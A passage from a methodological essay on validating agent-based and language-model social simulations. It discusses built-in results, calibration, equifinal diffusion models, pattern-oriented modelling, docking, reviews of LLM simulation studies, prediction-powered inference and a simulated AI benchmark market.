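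The card compares variations within an experiment, but it doesn't require the researcher to check that supposedly similar baselines agree. In the clustering experiment, a network from the same intermediate range of clustering as in that last case kept only 54 per cent of interactions within groups. The difference between the two experiments is at least twice the effect of who held the best positions, and the paper doesn't explain it.

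More seriously, a built-in result, such as the CMAG study's finding on autonomy, can hold under all these variations and receive the verdict "robust". The card would also need to include a control that could have produced the opposite result, along with the result it did produce.

The usual objection to such audits is that most research groups can't test every choice with several models and many seeds. Ye and colleagues reply that the checks should scale with the claim. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs enough checks to show that the result doesn't come from one prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests that vary the agents, their memory, their interactions and the measure. Policy advice needs the most checks, and researchers should not publish claims that no feasible audit could support. At each level, they should first test the choices most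 likely to offer another explanation for the result, and list those they left untested.

The reply is sound as long as the boldest sentence in the abstract sets the level of the claim. Some of the most informative controls also take little computation. Replacing agents' replies with random ones requires no language model. Counting the votes in the first round of a debate needs no new calls, because the answers are already in the log. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exam experiment, stopping after the first round would have saved 78 per cent of the tokens and changed accuracy by less than a point, with an interval from −5.1 to 3.4.

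## Does matching real data show that a result was not built in?

Suppose the designer of the small model of harm after a shock obtains records of real shocks in places without governance. Harm in those places faded by about 5 per cent a month, so the designer sets the ungoverned arm's decay rate to 0.05, and that arm now matches the records closely. The governed arm still has the veto and decay rate that the designer gave it, because nobody has records from a governed place. The finding that governance reduces harm still follows from those two settings. A simulation can match real data closely and still have a built-in result if the data don't bear on the assumptions that produce it.

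If the designer had also measured the veto and the decay rate in governed places, arithmetic would still determine which arm wins, but the values would come from observation. The measurements would then be the evidence for governance, and the simulation would only work out their consequences.

Setting the decay rate from the records is a form of calibration, adjusting a model's parameters until its output resembles observations. Validation is the broader task of checking whether the model supports the claim its author makes about the world. Many researchers treat a good fit as validation.

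### One curve, two mechanisms

Suppose that a new type of heating spreads through a town. In a copying model, households buy it after seeing it at an acquaintance's home. If F is the share of households that own it, F grows at a yearly rate of

q × F × (1 − F),

because each purchase needs an owner to copy and a household that has not bought yet. This gives an S-shaped curve,

F = 1 / (1 + exp[−q(t − m)]),

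where t is the year and m is the year in which ownership reaches half. In a price model, nobody influences anybody. The price falls steadily, and each household buys when it can afford to. If the purchase dates have a suitable bell-shaped spread around m (statisticians call it the logistic distribution), F follows exactly the same formula.

With q at 0.5 and m at 10, both models give ownership of 12 per cent in year 6, 50 per cent in year 10 and 95 per cent in year 16. But if people stopped copying each other after year 6, ownership would stay at 12 per cent in the copying model and still reach 95 per cent in the price model. Paying for demonstration homes would therefore speed up sales if the copying model were right, but waste a town's money if the price model were right. Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *How to keep it adequate*, call such models "equifinal", meaning that the available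 data can't be used to choose between them.

Neither model has predicted the curve, because the designer chose q and m to match it. The usual remedy is to split the data before fitting anything, fit the model to one part, predict the rest, and compare the errors with those of a simple alternative, such as extending the recent trend. This guards against a model that fits only because its author adjusted it enough times. In the heating example, though, both models would predict the next eight years equally well after being fitted to the first eight.

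Held-out data also become a weaker test when researchers reuse them. Troost and colleagues point out that researchers dissatisfied with the held-out score typically keep searching for a better model, so the held-out data end up helping to select the model. And good predictions carry over only to situations like those in the data. A model of farm incomes may predict ten held-out years very well and still fail once the climate has changed. Simulations of new policies often face this problem, because neither part of the data includes a policy that nobody has tried.

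### Several patterns at once

To choose between models that fit the same curve, ecologists can compare each model with several observed patterns, preferably at different levels. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) recommend this method in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. The researcher lists the patterns, writes rival versions of the agents' rule, runs each version, and discards those that fail to reproduce the patterns. Each pattern may be weak evidence by itself, but few wrong rules will reproduce all of them. Railsback (2005), one of the co-authors, adds in *Two new papers* that the patterns also help a designer make the model complex enough but not too complex.

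In the heating example, the copying model implies that when one household buys, its acquaintances tend to buy soon after. The price model implies that richer households buy first and that sales jump when the price drops. The town's total sales don't show either pattern, but household records would. Comparing the models with those records would still be an imperfect test, because acquaintances often have similar incomes and might buy at the same time without copying each other.

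Railsback and Bret Harvey had applied the approach to trout in 2002. They compared three rules for how a fish chooses where to feed: maximise current growth, maximise current survival, or maximise the chance of surviving and growing large enough to breed. They tested each rule against six patterns that biologists had observed, such as how trout respond to floods, predators and food shortages. Only the third rule reproduced all six. The result is persuasive because none of the patterns is written into that rule. If they had programmed the fish to move when a predator arrived, reproducing that response would not have been evidence for the rule.

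Readers therefore need to know which patterns guided the design and which the researcher kept for testing. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (2021) calls for making the method more explicit and accessible.

### Rebuilding the model and describing it completely

Another check is to rebuild the model. In 1996, Robert Axtell, Robert Axelrod, Joshua Epstein and Michael Cohen reproduced Axelrod's model of culture inside Sugarscape, a larger simulation that Epstein and Axtell had developed separately. They called this "docking" and distinguished three degrees of success, in which the two programs produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions of results, or only the same relationships, such as more cultural regions when there are more possible traits. Programs that draw their random numbers differently can rarely be expected to produce identical numbers,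 so researchers often aim for matching distributions.

Docking is good at finding errors and gaps in a model's description, such as the missing rule for ties that Edmonds and Hales found in the tag model, but it can't detect an assumption that both programs share. For example, any copy of the culture model that leaves out random trait changes will produce the same frozen borders as the original. A built-in result passes the test especially easily because every correct copy must reproduce it.

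Rebuilding a model requires a complete description. In 2006, Grimm and other ecologists published the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol for writing one. The overview covers the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, and the order of events. The design concepts include what the agents know and which processes are random. The details give the starting state, the input data and every formula, so that someone else could write the program.

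A 2010 update to ODD includes a question about which results emerge from the agents' behaviour and which the model's rules impose more directly. If the CMAG study had included an answer, it would have listed cooperation as emergent and autonomy as imposed. However, the protocol relies on authors to recognise the difference, which those who have produced an artefact have, by definition, failed to do.

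### What the conclusion needs

Troost and colleagues offer a more general way to decide what a researcher has to check. They write the argument behind a simulation in two premises:

1. If a simulation meets conditions U and produces result y from inputs x, we can conclude Z.
2. This simulation produces y from x and meets conditions U.

Troost and colleagues give the example of a simulation used to argue that climate change will increase poverty among farming households. Running the program shows that simulated farmers earn less when the climate changes. Validating the simulation means showing that it meets certain conditions, such as predicting real farm incomes reliably enough to support the conclusion. Each way of showing this depends on further assumptions. Comparing the simulation with past incomes requires assuming that the past represents the future, and comparing its mechanisms with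 real ones requires assuming that researchers know how farmers decide. Troost and colleagues set out a twelve-step protocol for justifying such choices from the start of a project, instead of relying on a single test at the end.

Matching more real data would not have been enough to support the CMAG study's main claim, that governance preserves autonomy. That claim requires that the score measures autonomy, that real safeguards reduce exposure about as much as the program's 0.70 multiplier does, and that the score could have counted against governance. The simulation could have matched a real platform's network, cooperation rate and spread of messages without supporting any of these premises.

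Anzola, in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, argues that modellers do not work the way textbooks describe. In textbooks, verification compares the program with the modeller's conceptual model, and validation compares the program with the world. In practice, modellers alternate between the two. When the program fails to reproduce a known case, they may change its parameters or code, or they may leave the program alone and change the conceptual model. They seldom report these steps. This makes agreement between a conceptual model and its program hard to interpret, because the modeller may have revised the conceptual model to fit the program.

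Anzola would treat bugs as debugging and everything else about the link between idea and program as validation. That seems sensible, because artefacts enter when theory is translated into a program. But his argument is philosophical, and he doesn't measure how many modellers follow the textbook.

### How researchers validate language-model simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that use several interacting language-model agents and aim to reproduce human social behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg selected them from 209 papers found in the Scopus academic database in March 2025, plus others from the reference lists of the relevant papers. One person coded the 35 studies.

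The studies' main checks were most often resemblance to well-known social patterns (14 studies), comparison with human data (12), and people's or language models' judgements of whether the behaviour was plausible (12). Some studies had more than one main check. Of the 35 studies, 22 relied mainly on subjective checks, and 15 used no other kind. Larooij and Törnberg name five studies that used a language model as a judge, in some cases alongside people, but give no total. One of these studies asked GPT-4 to distinguish AI-generated answers from human ones, a task that earlier research had found language models do unreliably.

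Larooij and Törnberg set a minimum standard with three parts. The check must concern the mechanism or outcome that the model is supposed to inform, the evidence must come from human data or preregistered experiments, and the results must hold across several runs. They don't count how many studies meet this standard, but they write that even studies with objective measures and real data "rarely achieve operational validity", meaning enough accuracy for the model's purpose. A typical failure is to check the wrong thing. If a simulation is about how a feed's algorithm affects users, the researcher needs to show that the agents share posts and form ties as people do, and showing that they write like people is little help.

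Most of the studies reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to cost. They estimate that a simple simulation with 100 agents costs $5 per run with a cheap model and $100 with a better one. They also estimate that a sweep of 1,000 runs with the better model would cost half a million dollars, although their own figures give $100,000. Most research groups could not afford either sum, but ten repeated runs with the cheap model would cost $50, so cost hardly explains why so many studies did only one run.

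Resemblance to a well-known pattern is especially weak evidence here because the language model may have been trained on descriptions of the pattern, as Barrie and Törnberg argued about the naming game. Nearly all of these studies used language models without further training, so calibration meant rewriting the prompts, usually to make the agents more believable. Each rewrite adjusts the simulation to fit, as changing q does, but leaves no number for a reader to examine.

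Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations are neither as simple as a theoretical model nor as accurate as an empirical one, and so apparently contribute neither theory nor findings to social science. That is too sweeping for the method as a whole, though it may be fair to many of the 35 studies. They do see a use for the simulations in developing early ideas.

### Matching the average and missing the spread

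*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that were published at leading venues or widely cited. Fourteen compared their results with some kind of real-world evidence. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked how much the agents differed from one another, and seven of those nine found less variety than among people.

In a model of protest by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each of 100 people joins once a certain number of others have joined. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, one person starts, another follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If everybody instead has the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts. A simulation could therefore match people's average willingness to protest exactly and still be wrong about whether a protest occurs.

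Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers claim only broad qualitative patterns, such as whether a group tends to converge, and avoid precise figures when their agents vary too little. They also recommend checking the agents' variety more carefully when the research question depends on it. This second step is essential because too little variety in Granovetter's model changes the qualitative pattern itself.

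### The case that these simulations are promising

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They regard five problems with language models as tractable: the models give answers that are too uniform, misrepresent some groups, too often produce answers that please the user, reach human-like answers by non-human processes, and may fail in unfamiliar situations.

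The strongest evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Anthis and colleagues write that it predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the effects, after adjusting for measurement error. The figure seems to be a correlation of 0.91, since an older model scored −9 per cent on the same measure and a squared correlation can't be negative. The share of variation predicted would then be about 83 per cent, which is still impressive. However, ordinary people who guessed the results scored 0.84, and Hewitt and colleagues did not report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to guess, for which a simulation would be most useful.

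In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a language model. The resulting agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

These successes don't contradict Larooij and Törnberg, who excluded the interview study because its agents don't interact. Predicting how individuals answer a questionnaire is a different task from predicting what happens when they influence one another. Interaction can enlarge a small error in each agent, as it did with persona layouts in the prisoner's dilemma, or shrink it, as it probably would in the epidemic.

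Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot studies and exploration, where missing an interesting possibility may be worse than a false alarm. They want researchers to test predictions on data that the language model can't have been trained on, and to register the predictions in advance alongside forecasts by human experts.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, see clear value in language-model agents for games and training exercises, but none in precise forecasts by unconstrained language models. For explanations, they require a hybrid in which ordinary code controls the environment and the language model has a limited role, and the hybrid must explain more than simple rules do. They warn that a rigorous environment may make untested agents seem credible.

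For exploration, they require the pattern to hold across seeds, paraphrased prompts and different language models. They also require that evidence could in principle contradict it. Only this last requirement might rule out a built-in result such as the integrity score in the second study by de Curtò and colleagues.

Even exploratory simulations can mislead if they produce effects too readily. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a model's two rates are that close, a significant simulated effect is almost no evidence of whether people will show it.

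### Calibrating against people

Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine simulated answers with some human ones and correct for the difference between the two. They explain that a small average error is not enough. Suppose a language model overestimates the donations of one party's voters by $2 and underestimates those of the other party's voters by $2. With equal numbers of voters from each party, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong by $4.

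The correction, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, works as follows for an average:

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the same people − average prediction for a larger group).

Suppose that 200 people rate a policy at 60 out of 100 on average. The language model predicts an average of 70 for those same people and 66 for 10,000 others from the same population. With λ at 1, the estimate is 60 − (70 − 66) = 56. If the model overestimates everybody by 10 points, that error cancels in the subtraction. The remaining 4-point difference suggests that the 200 happened to be more favourable than the population as a whole. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human average.

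The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. With n human answers, N predictions for other people and a correlation ρ between predictions and answers, the combined data are as precise for an average as

n / (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

human answers. In one study of moral dilemmas, researchers added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions and gained at most the equivalent of 1,275 more, or about 13 per cent. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Unlimited predictions would raise the gain only to about 14 per cent, and doubling the effective sample would require a correlation above 0.7. Hullman and colleagues add that better models may not help much, because people's answers are partly unpredictable.

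*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a related rule that researchers should use a language model's estimates only after calibrating them and showing that they are equivalent to human averages. It does not extend the rule to simulations of individual behaviour.

These methods suit surveys and experiments on separate people. In a simulated society, the result is one collective outcome, such as whether a town's institutions survive. Correcting it the same way would require outcomes from many comparable real towns, each paired with a simulated one. Correcting the individual agents is easier, but their errors can still combine in ways the correction doesn't cover.

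### Societies with no real counterpart

Many simulations have no real data to match. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that studies of new social phenomena often lack benchmark data or any human baseline, and a future economy of AI agents has no records.

Some simulated AI societies need a real counterpart less than they seem to, because their runs are direct evidence about the language models that took part. The naming-game runs of Flint Ashery and colleagues are an example. An author who extends the finding to people, to future models or to agents that handle real money does need a counterpart.

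Researchers can still check special cases where they know the right answer without any data. In GovSim, five scripted agents who each take 10 tons must leave the lake full. If both arms of a comparison have identical settings, they must tie on average. Anzola describes running a program with no agents to see whether it still reports effects of interaction. Such tests catch errors, but they don't support new claims about the world.

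The components of a simulation can also be tested separately. Anthis and colleagues suggest this for studies that would be impossible with people, such as a large change in government policy. Researchers can still test whether people respond to one offer, rule or message as the agents do. A mismatch is evidence against the simulation, but even if the responses match, how the components fit together remains an assumption.

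A recent simulation of a market with no observable counterpart combines several of these checks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies that compete for users and funding, partly through their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Each company's model has six capabilities, which each benchmark weights differently. Keeping benchmark questions private, rather than making them all public, narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three.

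The direction depends on a simple sum. In the program, a private benchmark has slightly different weights from the public version, so the score changes by the total of

capability × (private weight − public weight).

Moving 0.1 of a benchmark's weight from knowledge, where a model scores 0.5, to reasoning, where it scores 0.7, raises the model's benchmark score by 0.02 although the model is no better. Dave and colleagues rescored the companies' final capabilities with both sets of weights and reproduced the direction of change on all 13 benchmarks. When they used the starting capabilities, they got the direction wrong on three. The result therefore depended on the run as well as the weights, because the companies had invested during the run in what the benchmarks reward.

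They tested a special case in which the benchmarks became private but the weights stayed the same. Each gap then widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, roughly as often as expected by chance. With different weights, the same three gaps had widened in all ten runs with language-model planners. They also tested a rival model that replaced the language models with simple rules, and the direction agreed on 12 of 13 benchmarks. They note that this agreement does not test the scoring formula, because both versions use it.

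Dave and colleagues also label each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated. The benchmarks' weights are stipulated, and every score depends on them. Which gaps widen also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When the initial set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. They therefore offer as a hypothesis their finding that private questions widen the gap where they shift credit towards capabilities companies have already invested in. Other researchers could look for such a shift in real benchmarks.

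None of these checks can show the effects of a process that the designer left out. For example, no company can enter or leave the simulated market. If private benchmarks would attract new competitors or drive existing ones out, the simulation could not show it with either language models or rule-based planners, however many times Dave and colleagues ran it.
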